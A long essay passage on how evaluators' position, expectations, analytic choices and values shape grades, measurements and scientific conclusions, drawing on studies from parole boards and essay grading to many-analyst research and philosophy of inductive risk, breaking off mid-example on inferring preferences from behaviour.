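The obvious remedy is for Canvas to put submissions in random order by default. The same students would then no longer be graded last every time, though the last ten submissions would be graded no better. Suppose a class has sixty students and the estimates in the table are correct. In alphabetical order, the last ten students score about 0.11 standard deviations below the class average on every assignment because of their position. In random order, position typically moves a student's score by about 0.07 standard deviations on one assignment,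 but by less than 0.02 on the average of sixteen, because good and bad positions largely cancel out over the year.

Shorter queues would address the decline itself. Pei and colleagues suggest hiring more graders for large classes, although this would introduce more differences in severity between graders. The idea for the study came partly from data labelling for AI, which Pei describes as similarly long and tedious but already randomised. Labelling also raises the question of whether a rater's state affects what a model learns.

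### The hungry judges

The most famous evidence that tired people judge more harshly comes from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's analysis of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The boards' day is split into three sessions by a snack break and lunch. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after the break. The researchers cautiously suggested that repeated decisions exhaust judges, who then take the easy option of refusing.

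*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) shows how scheduling could produce much of this pattern even if the judges were never tired or hungry. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge who wants to finish before lunch won't start a case that looks long, so the cases heard just before the break will mostly be short ones, which more often end in unfavourable rulings.

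In one of Glöckner's simulations, 36 of every 100 cases deserve a favourable ruling. With five minutes left before the break, 12 per cent of these are short enough to finish, compared with 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones. That leaves about 4 favourable and 29 unfavourable cases, so only about 13 per cent of the cases the judge hears at that point end favourably. The longer case she postpones becomes the first one after lunch, which raises the share of favourable rulings at the start of the next session.

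This explanation needs the judge, or someone in the office, to guess roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say the boards didn't know the details in advance. When Glöckner removed this foresight from his simulations, the share of favourable rulings fell by only about 15 percentage points. Even that fall came from the original researchers' decision to drop the last 5 per cent of cases in each session, combined with a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow one another. The simulated share started at about 45 per cent instead of 65, and it is hard to explain from the simulations why the share started so high in the first session of the day.

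Other critics, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, interviewed people involved in the parole process and learned that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole anyway, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner notes that they didn't say whether it was as steep.

The size of the original effect is also suspicious. Glöckner converts it to nearly two standard deviations, while an experiment across 23 laboratories found that mental exhaustion had an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. That difference is enormous, even though real work may exhaust people more than a laboratory task. The parole data are a poor basis for estimating how much hunger or tiredness would change a teacher's marks, though they can't rule out some effect, and Glöckner doesn't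 claim that they do.

### What the grader already believes

The evidence is better for prior opinion, because experimenters can easily give graders the same essay with different information about the student. *Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) combined 23 analyses from 20 such experiments, with 1,935 graders. The information included race or ethnic background, educational difficulties, physical attractiveness and poor earlier work. On average, marks differed by 0.36 standard deviations depending on what graders had been told or shown.

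If marks follow a bell curve, this means the average mark in the favoured group is higher than about 64 per cent of the marks in the other group. With the spread of marks in Brimi's study, the difference would be about 3.5 points out of 100. That is roughly a third of the typical distance between one teacher's mark and the average, so who grades an essay usually matters more than what that person has heard about the pupil. But a pupil with a bad reputation may lose those points with every teacher who knows about it.

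Malouff and Thorsteinsson found no significant difference in the size of the bias between primary school and university work, or between kinds of information. With only 23 analyses, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the result doesn't show that all kinds of information are equally harmful. The true average may be smaller than 0.36 if researchers who found no bias were less likely to publish. In a large psychology replication project that Glöckner mentions, the originally published effects were, on average, twice as large as those in the replications.

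In *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students*, Malouff, Stein and colleagues (2014) tested for the halo effect by randomly dividing 159 academics and teaching assistants into three groups. One group graded a good oral presentation by a student, another graded a poor presentation by the same student, and the third saw no presentation. All three groups then graded the same piece of the student's written work. The group that had seen the good presentation gave it the highest marks, and the group that had seen the poor one gave it the lowest.

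A teacher can reasonably use a student's earlier work to estimate how good the student is overall, but an essay mark is supposed to describe the essay. Letting the presentation influence the essay mark also counts the presentation twice. If each makes up half of the final grade and a good presentation adds 3 points to the essay mark, the student gains an extra 1.5 points in the final grade.

Anonymous marking deals with this directly, because a grader who doesn't know whose essay it is can't be swayed by her opinion of the student. The group that saw no presentation was in effect marking anonymously. Anonymity doesn't make a grader less strict or tired, though, and it only works if the essay doesn't reveal who wrote it. A teacher may recognise the handwriting or remember a draft, and the essay may contain clues about the student's background.

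### Clues inside the work

David Quinn describes an experiment in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* in which he showed 1,549 American teachers a short piece about a weekend, supposedly by a boy in second grade. The piece had two versions, which differed only in the name of the boy's brother, a clue that anonymous marking would have left in place. The brother was called Dashawn in one version, to suggest a Black author, and Connor in the other, to suggest a white one.

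The teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level, with no stated criteria. About 35 per cent of those who read the Connor version rated it at grade level or above, compared with about 30 per cent for the Dashawn version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. They then used a four-level rubric, which ran from failing to recount an event to giving a well-elaborated account of one. On the rubric, about 37 per cent of each group gave one of the top two ratings.

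In exploratory analyses, white teachers showed a gap of about 8 points on the vague scale, and teachers of colour showed no evidence of one. Quinn measured the teachers' racial attitudes with direct questions and with a test of how quickly they associated Black and white faces with words for competence. Neither measure predicted which teachers would grade with more bias. He accepts that the measures may be poor or the sample too small. Still, the result gives a school little reason to think it could find the biased graders by testing their attitudes, whereas it can use a rubric without knowing who they are.

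If the two groups of teachers were about the same size, the margin of error is nearly as large as the 4.7-point gap, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to about 9 points. The margin for the rubric is just as wide, so a remaining bias of 3 or 4 points could have gone undetected.

Quinn mentions other limits. The rubric always came after the vague scale, the two scales had different lengths, and the teachers had no time pressure and didn't know the child. He also cites earlier research suggesting that rubrics don't improve reliability unless teachers learn how to use them.

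The rubric was also narrower. It covered only how well the boy recounted an event, while "at grade level" could cover spelling, grammar, organisation and creativity. The teachers may have been fairer because the criteria were clear, or because they no longer had to judge the qualities where their expectations had most influence. A school that also wants to grade creativity would need criteria for it, and Quinn's experiment doesn't show whether those would work equally well.

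## Do measuring instruments and statistical analysis escape expectation?

Measuring instead of grading may not free evaluators from their expectations. An astronomer timing a star or a statistician analysing a dataset seems to have much less to decide than Quinn's teachers did when they graded stories, because the answer comes from a clock or a calculation. But people read the clocks, handle the laboratory animals and choose the calculations, and researchers have found human error at each of these points.

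### Timing a star

In the 1790s, astronomers at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich timed stars as they crossed the meridian, the north–south line overhead. They used these timings to set the observatory's clock, on which estimates of longitude depended. Mollon and Perkins (1996), in *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796*, describe the method. The observer looked through a telescope with five vertical wires while listening to a clock that beat once a second. At each wire, he noted how far the star was from it on the last beat before the star crossed and on the first beat after. If the star was 3 units short of the wire on one beat and 7 units past it on the next, it had crossed three-tenths of a second after the earlier beat. He then averaged the readings from all five wires.

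Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, believed this method was accurate to about a tenth of a second. But his assistant, David Kinnebrook, recorded the stars 0.8 seconds later than he did, and in January 1796 Maskelyne dismissed him. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel later compared himself with other experienced observers and found that they differed too. According to Hoffmann (2007), Bessel wrote in 1823 of an "involuntary constant difference" between observers. Other astronomers came to call it the personal equation. Museums Victoria explains that they tested observers often to calculate each person's usual error and allow for it. If one observer records the same stars 0.8 seconds later than another, subtracting 0.8 seconds from all his times puts the two on the same scale.

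Averaging could not have removed the steady difference between Maskelyne's and Kinnebrook's timings. Mollon and Perkins used the raw readings to measure how much the intervals between successive wires varied for a single star. The typical standard deviation was 0.27 seconds for Maskelyne and 0.46 for Kinnebrook in October 1795. If the wires were evenly spaced and the errors independent, the random error in a five-wire average was roughly 0.08 seconds for Maskelyne and 0.14 for Kinnebrook. The steady difference between the two men was several times larger than either.

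Subtracting a constant also has limits, because it works only while the observer's habits stay the same. Kinnebrook's readings had become more erratic than a year earlier, and he had begun rounding most of them to the nearest second. Mollon and Perkins also had no outside measure of when the stars crossed, so they could say only that Kinnebrook was late compared with Maskelyne, who, like a principal examiner, had supplied the standard himself. Maskelyne may not have been a neutral judge, either. Kinnebrook's letters show that Maskelyne had been pressing him to marry a friend's niece, and Kinnebrook declined less than a fortnight before his dismissal. Mollon and Perkins conclude that Kinnebrook was a poor observer, though this may not have been why he lost his job.

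### Bright rats and dull rats

Unlike the personal equation, the errors that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal studied depended on what the researcher hoped to find. In an experiment he ran with Kermit Fode, Rosenthal gave 12 psychology students five rats each to train in a maze. All the rats were of the same strain, but he told six students that theirs had been bred to do well in mazes, and the other six that theirs would probably do poorly.

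Rosenthal (1963) reports in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* that students who expected bright rats got better learning from them, and that a second experiment with rats had a similar result. The p-values were .01 and .02, so differences this large would be unlikely if the labels had no effect. P-values don't measure the size of an effect, and with six students in each group any estimate of it would be rough. When Rosenthal revealed the deception in one of the experiments, the students with "dull" rats were interested to hear how he had fooled the others, but insisted that their own rat really had been dull.

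Rosenthal's experiments with people gave clearer evidence of the size of the effect. In three experiments, 30 experimenters asked about 375 people to rate how successful the faces in photographs looked, from −10 to +10. Rosenthal told half the experimenters to expect an average of about +5 and half to expect about −5, though all of them read out the same instructions. In each experiment, every experimenter who expected high ratings got a higher average than every experimenter who expected low ones. If expectation had no effect, ten experimenters randomly split into two groups of five would produce this result only once in 252 times. Across several studies, the expectations of 36 experimenters with no special incentive accounted for 18 per cent of the variance in their results.

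Some experimenters made recording mistakes that favoured their hypothesis, but these were few, and Rosenthal did his own calculations from the raw data. The cheating he knew about mostly weakened the effect, for example when students prodded their "dull" rats to make them run. The students' treatment of the rats probably changed how well the animals learned. If so, an automatic timer at the end of the maze would have recorded every run correctly, and the "bright" rats would still have done better.

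The remedy is to keep the labels from the person handling the rats, as in double-blind drug trials, where neither doctor nor patient knows who is getting the drug. Anonymous marking works the same way. Blinding removes the influence of the label, but somebody still has to decide that running a maze is a good test of a rat's intelligence.

Rosenthal found some expectancy effect in all twelve studies from his programme that could be tested for it, though the weakest had a p-value of .08. These results came from one group of researchers who were themselves looking for the effect. A student's thesis on intelligence testing found no such effect, although Rosenthal questioned whether its experimenters had taken in what they were supposed to expect. Experimenters with a stronger incentive to get the expected result, or more explicit instructions to do so, tended to get the opposite result.

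### How sure physicists are

Measurements in physics still depend partly on judgement, even though a physicist's expectations cannot change a physical constant. Physicists publish an uncertainty with each measurement to show how far it is likely to be from the true value. They can estimate noise from the scatter of repeated readings, but to estimate bias, which they call systematic error, somebody has to think of the possible faults, such as a badly calibrated scale, and judge how large each might be.

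Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants. They found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small and compared this with the overconfidence psychologists find when people estimate how sure they are.

Underestimating uncertainty can make results seem much more reliable than they are. Suppose a laboratory's errors follow a bell curve, and it reports an uncertainty of one standard deviation. About 68 per cent of its results should fall within the stated uncertainty of the truth. If the true standard deviation is twice as large, only about 38 per cent will. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if a result is five standard deviations from what they would expect without a new phenomenon. The chance of a random fluctuation that large in the right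 direction is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the true standard deviation is twice their estimate, the result is only 2.5 standard deviations away, and the chance is about 1 in 160.

A laboratory could state wider uncertainties, but then its results would rule out less. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, asks whether physicists should favour safety or precision. The answer depends partly on whether being wrong or being uninformative would be worse, which they can't determine from their instruments.

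### One dataset, many answers

Scientists who disagree about a result have often used different data. To see how much the analysis alone matters, researchers can give the same data to many analysts. In *Many analysts, one dataset*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players.

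The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, and these ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Suppose a light-skinned player gets a red card in 4 of every 1,000 games. The lowest estimate would then mean 3.6 red cards per 1,000 games for a dark-skinned player, the median 5.2 and the highest 11.6. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. No team found a significant effect in the other direction, so the teams disagreed more about the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence than about the effect's direction.

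Much of the teams' choice was about which other facts to take into account, and they used 21 different combinations. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs, nor their expertise, nor other analysts' ratings of their methods readily explained the spread of results. Competent people made different choices that they could all defend, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole spread to prejudice.

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study on a more political question. About 160 researchers, working in teams, used the same survey data from several countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The later analysis described below covers 71 of the teams, which produced 1,253 estimates. Most were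 close to zero, but they ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and no two teams made all the same major decisions. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a similar result from brain imaging, where 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses and no two prepared the data the same way.

Part of the spread in the teams' results may come from the question they were asked. *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) argues that the immigration study tested several hypotheses. Teams could measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the number arriving each year, and could look at support for six kinds of policy. That makes 12 pairings of measure and policy before anyone chooses a statistical method. Immigration might well reduce support for housing programmes without affecting support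 for pensions, so two teams could report different answers and both be right.

The question about red cards is similarly vague. It could be about whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall, or whether they get more for the same foul. If dark-skinned players more often play in defence, where players commit more serious fouls, a team should adjust for position only if it is answering the second question. If two teams answered different questions, the difference between their estimates would then be weak evidence of how reliable analysts are.

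Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, largely accept the need for more careful hypotheses, but say they were trying to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. This defence is reasonable, because a reader of one published study usually sees only one interpretation of the question and may not realise that another would have given a different answer. But the spread then measures disagreement about what to estimate as well as how to estimate it, and a more precise question would remove some of it.

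### Did the analysts' politics matter?

Before the teams began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the answers to test whether researchers found what suited their politics. They classed 31 of the 71 teams as pro-immigration and 9 as anti-immigration. The average estimate was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams, where a positive number means immigration increases support for social policy.

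This raw gap of 0.033 is small, but it grew to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for other differences between the teams, mainly the researchers' academic disciplines. A gap that size would move a team from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd. The standard error was 0.031, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.15, which means the influence could be minor or very large.

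To find what produced the gap, they also examined five of the teams' decisions, such as how to measure immigration and which survey years to include, and averaged the estimates from each combination of choices. The teams' choices among these combinations accounted for 68 per cent of the adjusted gap. However, if only one team used a combination, its average is that team's own result, so some of the 68 per cent may come from the way it was calculated.

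The 2022 study concluded that researchers' characteristics didn't explain the results. Borjas and Breznau think it reached this conclusion because its main statistical model held the teams' methods constant. If politics affects results through the choice of method, comparing only teams that used the same method will hide the effect. This is a good argument for leaving the methods out of the model, but it doesn't establish that politics affects the results.

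In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. Their main objection is to the adjustment for discipline, which gives each category of discipline its own baseline. If a category contains only one team, the baseline absorbs that team's average result, so the team contributes nothing to the comparison between political views. They say this effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which went against the hypothesis. When they changed the categories to include these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the 2022 study's way of constructing and weighting the estimates.

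In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny any coding error and stand by their conclusions. But even if there was no error, a finding about 71 teams that depends on how four are classified is weak evidence. The teams' politics were also not randomly assigned, unlike the labels on Rosenthal's rats.

It is also unclear which result a supporter of immigration would want. A reader commenting on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes. The study provides strong evidence that analysts' choices affect results, but much weaker evidence that their politics determine those choices.

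### Hiding the result until the method is fixed

An analyst who can see the result may let it influence her choices without noticing. Suppose earlier laboratories have measured some quantity as 100, and a new team gets 104. The team looks for reasons why its number is too high and finds three small faults, each of which had raised the result by 1. Correcting them gives 101, which looks believable, so the team stops looking. But three other faults had each lowered the result by 1. Correcting all six would have brought it back to 104, so the published result is 3 too low even though every correction the team made was right.

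Physicists developed blind analysis to prevent this. One version has the following steps:

1. A computer adds a secret number to the result, or a colleague does so. If the secret number is 17, the team sees 121 instead of 104.
2. The team chooses its corrections, decides which readings to exclude and estimates the uncertainty. It can test these choices on simulated data, or on other data where the hidden result doesn't matter.
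3. The team fixes the method in writing and agrees to publish whatever result it gives.
4. Someone reveals the secret number, and the team subtracts it.

At the second step, the team can't tell whether a correction moves the result towards 100 or away from it, so it has no reason to stop after three corrections. If the team discovers an obvious mistake after the fourth step, it can fix the mistake, but it should say so and also report the result from before the correction.

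Other experiments have no single number to disguise. A team looking for a new particle might instead hide all the readings in the range where the particle would appear, and develop its method using the rest.

Blind analysis stops the result from influencing the method. It doesn't make different analysts choose the same method, so 29 blinded teams could still produce 29 estimates of the effect of skin colour on red cards. It also gives less protection if an analyst already knows which methods tend to favour her side. Someone who has worked on immigration for years, for example, may know that a particular measure usually gives a negative answer, and could choose it without looking at the data. Blind analysis wouldn't have helped with Rosenthal's rats either, because the students' expectations had probably affected the animals before there was anything to analyse, so he would have needed to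 blind the students.

### Reporting every defensible result

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists every decision and every defensible option for each, then runs all the combinations and reports the whole range of results instead of choosing one method. The five decisions that Borjas and Breznau examined would give 32 combinations even if each had only two options. Ten such decisions would give 1,024.

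If nearly all the combinations give a similar answer, the choice of method matters little. If the answers vary, the analyst can find out which decisions are responsible, though this may take some work. In the immigration data, no single decision explained much of the variation, but combinations of decisions did. A many-analyst study covers fewer analyses because, according to *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, it includes only those that independent analysts considered most appropriate. This can be an advantage, since somebody has thought about each one.

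A multiverse analysis prevents an analyst from running many versions and publishing only her favourite. She must still decide which versions are defensible, and the results can depend heavily on that decision. Auspurg has warned that unjustified models can obscure the results of justified ones. If two sound analyses find an effect of 0.10 and 98 poor ones find an effect of zero, the average is 0.002. The proportion of models that find an effect is therefore not the probability that the effect is real.

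Both sides in the dispute about politics ran many models. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 combinations of their own specifications and found a significant effect in 88 per cent of them, using a threshold of p < 0.10, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. In a passage quoted in the blog post, Auspurg and Brüderl reported estimating 84 models that classified disciplines and weighted the results in other ways. Only three of these, the original model and two close variants, showed a significant positive effect.

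The two sides could make more progress by agreeing on a list of models before either saw any results, so that neither could choose the list to suit its conclusion. This would combine multiverse analysis with blinding. They would still measure public support for social policy by the answers to a few survey questions, and any fault in those questions would affect every model on the list.

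## Could any evaluation be free of judgement in principle?

Anonymous marking, random grading order and blind analysis each remove a particular influence on a result. Philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether an evaluation could be free of human judgement altogether, mostly by asking whether a scientist can test a hypothesis without relying on moral or political values. Their arguments also apply to examinations, because an examiner who passes a candidate accepts the hypothesis that the candidate is competent.

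In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) thought the usual arguments against value-free science were weak. Critics pointed out that scientists bring their preferences into the laboratory, but defenders could reply that scientists should try to minimise the influence of those preferences. Critics also pointed out that choosing a research problem requires a value judgement, but defenders could reply that scientists make this choice before the science begins. Rudner therefore looked for a value judgement that even a perfectly impartial scientist would have to make.

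### How much evidence is enough

Rudner started from the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but we could be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

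Suppose an examiner has to decide whether to license a bus driver. She thinks that wrongly passing an incompetent candidate is four times as bad as wrongly failing a competent one, so she counts the harm of a wrongful pass as 4 and of a wrongful fail as 1. Let p be the probability that the candidate is competent. If she passes him, the expected harm is 4(1 − p), and if she fails him, it is p. Passing him is better if

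4(1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.8.

In general, if a wrongful pass is k times as bad as a wrongful fail, the examiner should pass a candidate only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.95 if a wrongful pass is 19 times as bad.

A second examiner, who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, could watch the same driving test, agree that p is 0.7, and pass the candidate the first examiner fails. Neither has misread the evidence. A longer test would often bring their verdicts together by moving p closer to 0 or 1, but it could never make either examiner completely certain.

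Scientists can't avoid the choice by following a convention, such as the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual thresholds. A researcher who adopts one without thinking about it still accepts a particular balance between false alarms and missed discoveries. Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis commits scientists to some view of the harms of error, whether or not they have consciously weighed them.

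### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from the same argument. He thought that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Instead, he thought they should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

His main example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus, which a doctor may want to give to children and a vet to pet monkeys. Suppose tests show a 99 per cent probability that the batch is safe. If the doctor thinks using a bad batch is 999 times as bad as discarding a good one, she needs a probability above 99.9 per cent. If the vet thinks it is only 19 times as bad, he needs one above 95 per cent. The vet should use the vaccine and the doctor shouldn't, so a scientist who declares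 it safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. Always applying the strictest standard wouldn't help, because it would be wrong for everyone with less at stake.

The driving examiner could likewise report that p is 0.7 and let each bus company decide whether to hire the candidate. This would be better if the companies had different needs, since a company that only moves empty buses around a depot could accept more risk. Jeffrey's proposal moves the value judgement to the people who will act on the result, who are often better placed to make it, but they still have to decide whether the candidate may drive.

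Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it didn't resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

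Jeffrey's answer is reasonable, because being 70 per cent confident is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. But an examiner who reports a probability still has to decide when to stop testing, and that decision depends partly on the harm a wrong figure could do. She has good reason, for example, to test bus drivers for longer than typists. This judgement often matters less than the original one. If further testing would leave her estimate between 0.68 and 0.72, a company that requires 0.8 will reject the candidate anyway.

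In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that, for practical reasons, these scientists can't avoid value judgements when they communicate their results.

### Judgements before the final result

Jeffrey's proposal also assumes that scientists can reach a probability without making value judgements. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that they often can't. The philosopher Carl Hempel had used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas points out that scientists take similar risks when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, usually before they report a probability.

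Her examples come from research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats different daily doses for two years and then examined slides of the rats' livers. A pathologist read the slides again in 1980 for the American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and a team of seven read them in 1990 at the paper industry's request. Douglas's figures for female rats show how much the readings differed.

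| Daily dose per kilogram of body weight | Rats with liver tumours, 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 nanogram | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 nanograms | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 nanograms | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At a dose of 10 nanograms, the 1980 reading found three times as many rats with tumours as the 1990 reading. The 1980 reading also found more tumours in rats given no dioxin, so part of the difference cancels when we compare dosed rats with undosed ones. Subtracting the rate in undosed rats leaves an increase of about 30 percentage points in the 1978 reading, 35 in 1980 and 16 in 1990. The estimated effect of the same dose on the same rats still differed more than twofold.

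A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as a tumour will seldom overlook a danger, but may lead governments to regulate a chemical more strictly than necessary. Counting none of them will save industry money but may expose the public to harm. Douglas argues that pathologists should consider these consequences when deciding how to classify doubtful cases. Hiding the dose from them wouldn't have solved the problem, because the higher doses caused liver damage that a pathologist would recognise.

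These figures don't show that anyone's values caused the differences. The reading for the paper industry showed the fewest tumours, but by 1990 pathologists had also adopted a new system for classifying liver abnormalities. Even with that system, the seven pathologists disagreed on some slides and decided by majority vote. All three readings showed clear increases at the two higher doses and no significant increase at the lowest. The regulators' conclusion that high doses cause tumours in these rats therefore didn't depend on which reading they used, although their estimate of the danger did.

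The scientists then had to decide whether dioxin is harmless below some dose. A study with 50 rats at each dose can't settle this. If a low dose caused tumours in 1 rat in 100, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that it caused none in a group of 50. Researchers who believe there is a safe dose can point to the liver damage at high doses, which may have caused the tumours. Others can reply that the study was too small to detect the effect of a low dose. Governments that assumed there was a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than governments that assumed there wasn't.

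Douglas limits the role that values should play. They can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they can't be evidence themselves, so wanting a claim to be true is still no reason to believe it. The driving examiner may require a probability of 0.8 that the candidate is competent, because incompetent drivers kill people, but she shouldn't raise her estimate from 0.7 to 0.8 because she likes the candidate. Values also matter little if there is almost no chance of error, or if an error would affect nobody outside the research.

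### Claims weak enough to be safe

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, accepts that scientists who must give a plain answer to an uncertain question have to make choices of this kind, but he denies that they must give one. They could report the whole range of tumour counts and show how the estimated danger changes with each reading of the slides, each theory about safe doses and each significance threshold. The government could then decide how much risk to accept. Betz thinks this matters because, in a democracy, legitimate political institutions, not a handful of experts, should choose society's goals.

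In a later book, Douglas replied that an estimate of uncertainty can also be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is a moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is practically certain. "Dioxin may be harmful at this dose, as far as we know" is much less likely to be wrong than an estimate of how many people it will harm. He suggests that a claim should be as certain as the facts people already rely on, such as that Africa is larger than Australia. We could conceivably be wrong about these too, but nobody considers that possibility when making a decision.

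Betz's practical example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from processes that scientists barely understand to quantities for which they can give a full probability distribution. At each level, the IPCC advises authors to make only the kind of statement that their knowledge supports.

Betz is probably right that scientists can replace almost any doubtful claim with a weaker one that no sensible person would dispute, but the weaker claim may be useless. A regulator who learns only that dioxin may be harmful knows little more than before. Scientists therefore have to balance the risk of error against the risk of giving no help, and what helps depends on the decision the regulator has to make. They must also choose which models to include in the range, as in a multiverse analysis.

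Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time or money to find and report every uncertainty, and he treats value freedom as an ideal to approach. *Inductive risk*, a paper in *Theoria*, similarly describes the ideal as avoiding significant value judgements "as much as possible". The aim is reasonable even if nobody can fully achieve it, just as an exam board can try to reduce marking errors without expecting to eliminate them.

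But hedging helps less with a verdict on quality. Of the two essays from the beginning, one had the better argument and the other the better spelling. "If argument has 70 per cent of the weight, the first essay wins by 7.5 to 6.6" is arithmetic, so even someone who cares only about spelling can agree with it. But it doesn't establish which essay is better, and to award a prize someone has to choose the weights.

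### When every property counts equally

A board cannot avoid choosing weights by giving every property of an essay the same weight. The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed why in a theorem he published in 1969. It became known as the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that, if all properties count equally, a duckling and a swan have as much in common as two swans do.

Suppose three pupils, Amir, Beth and Carl, hand in essays with the following properties.

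| Pupil | Good argument | Good spelling | Argument and spelling equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | No | Yes |

If we look only at argument and spelling, Amir's essay matches Beth's on one property and Carl's on neither, so it seems more like Beth's. But if we include the last column, every pair of essays matches on exactly one property, so no pair is more alike than any other.

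Logic alone gives us no reason to treat good spelling as more basic than the property in the last column. That property looks contrived because we defined it using the other two, but we could just as well start with "good argument" and "equally good" and define good spelling from those. An essay would then have good spelling if it had both of these properties or neither.

To state the theorem in general, we can represent each property by the set of essays that have it. With n essays there are 2ⁿ possible sets, including the empty set and the set of all essays. For any two essays, we can extend each set of the other essays in four ways, by adding both, neither, only the first or only the second. The two essays match when we add both or neither, so they match on exactly half of the properties. With 20 essays, there are 1,048,576 properties and every pair matches on 524,288.

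Each essay also belongs to exactly half of the sets. A board that gave one mark for every property an essay had would therefore give every essay the same total. To group or rank the essays, the board has to count some properties more than others, and logic doesn't determine which.

The theorem assumes that all properties count equally, and we have no reason to accept that. So it doesn't show that one weighting is as good as another, or that the difference between ducks and swans is imaginary. Evidence can often show that some properties are more useful than others for a particular purpose. Grouping birds by ancestry lets biologists predict a bird's anatomy far better than grouping them by the day of the week someone first photographed them. A publisher hiring proofreaders could similarly check whether good spelling in an application predicts good work. But the publisher would first have to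 decide that it wanted proofreaders and not novelists.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the weights reflect one person's taste. Everyone involved might agree on them for good reasons.

### Inferring what people value from their choices

People make mistakes, so their choices don't always show what they value. This complicates the idea that an observer could work out the weights from people's choices, without anyone having to state them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine this idea in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, for AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they do.

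Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. A reward function, R, gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, habits and errors. An explanation fits whenever p(R) = π, where π is what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose that whenever a teacher compares two essays, she prefers the longer one. At least three explanations fit.

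| Explanation | Value of choosing the long essay | Value of choosing the short essay | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to choose long essays and succeeds | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| She wants to avoid long essays and always fails | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| She doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Picks the long essay out of habit |

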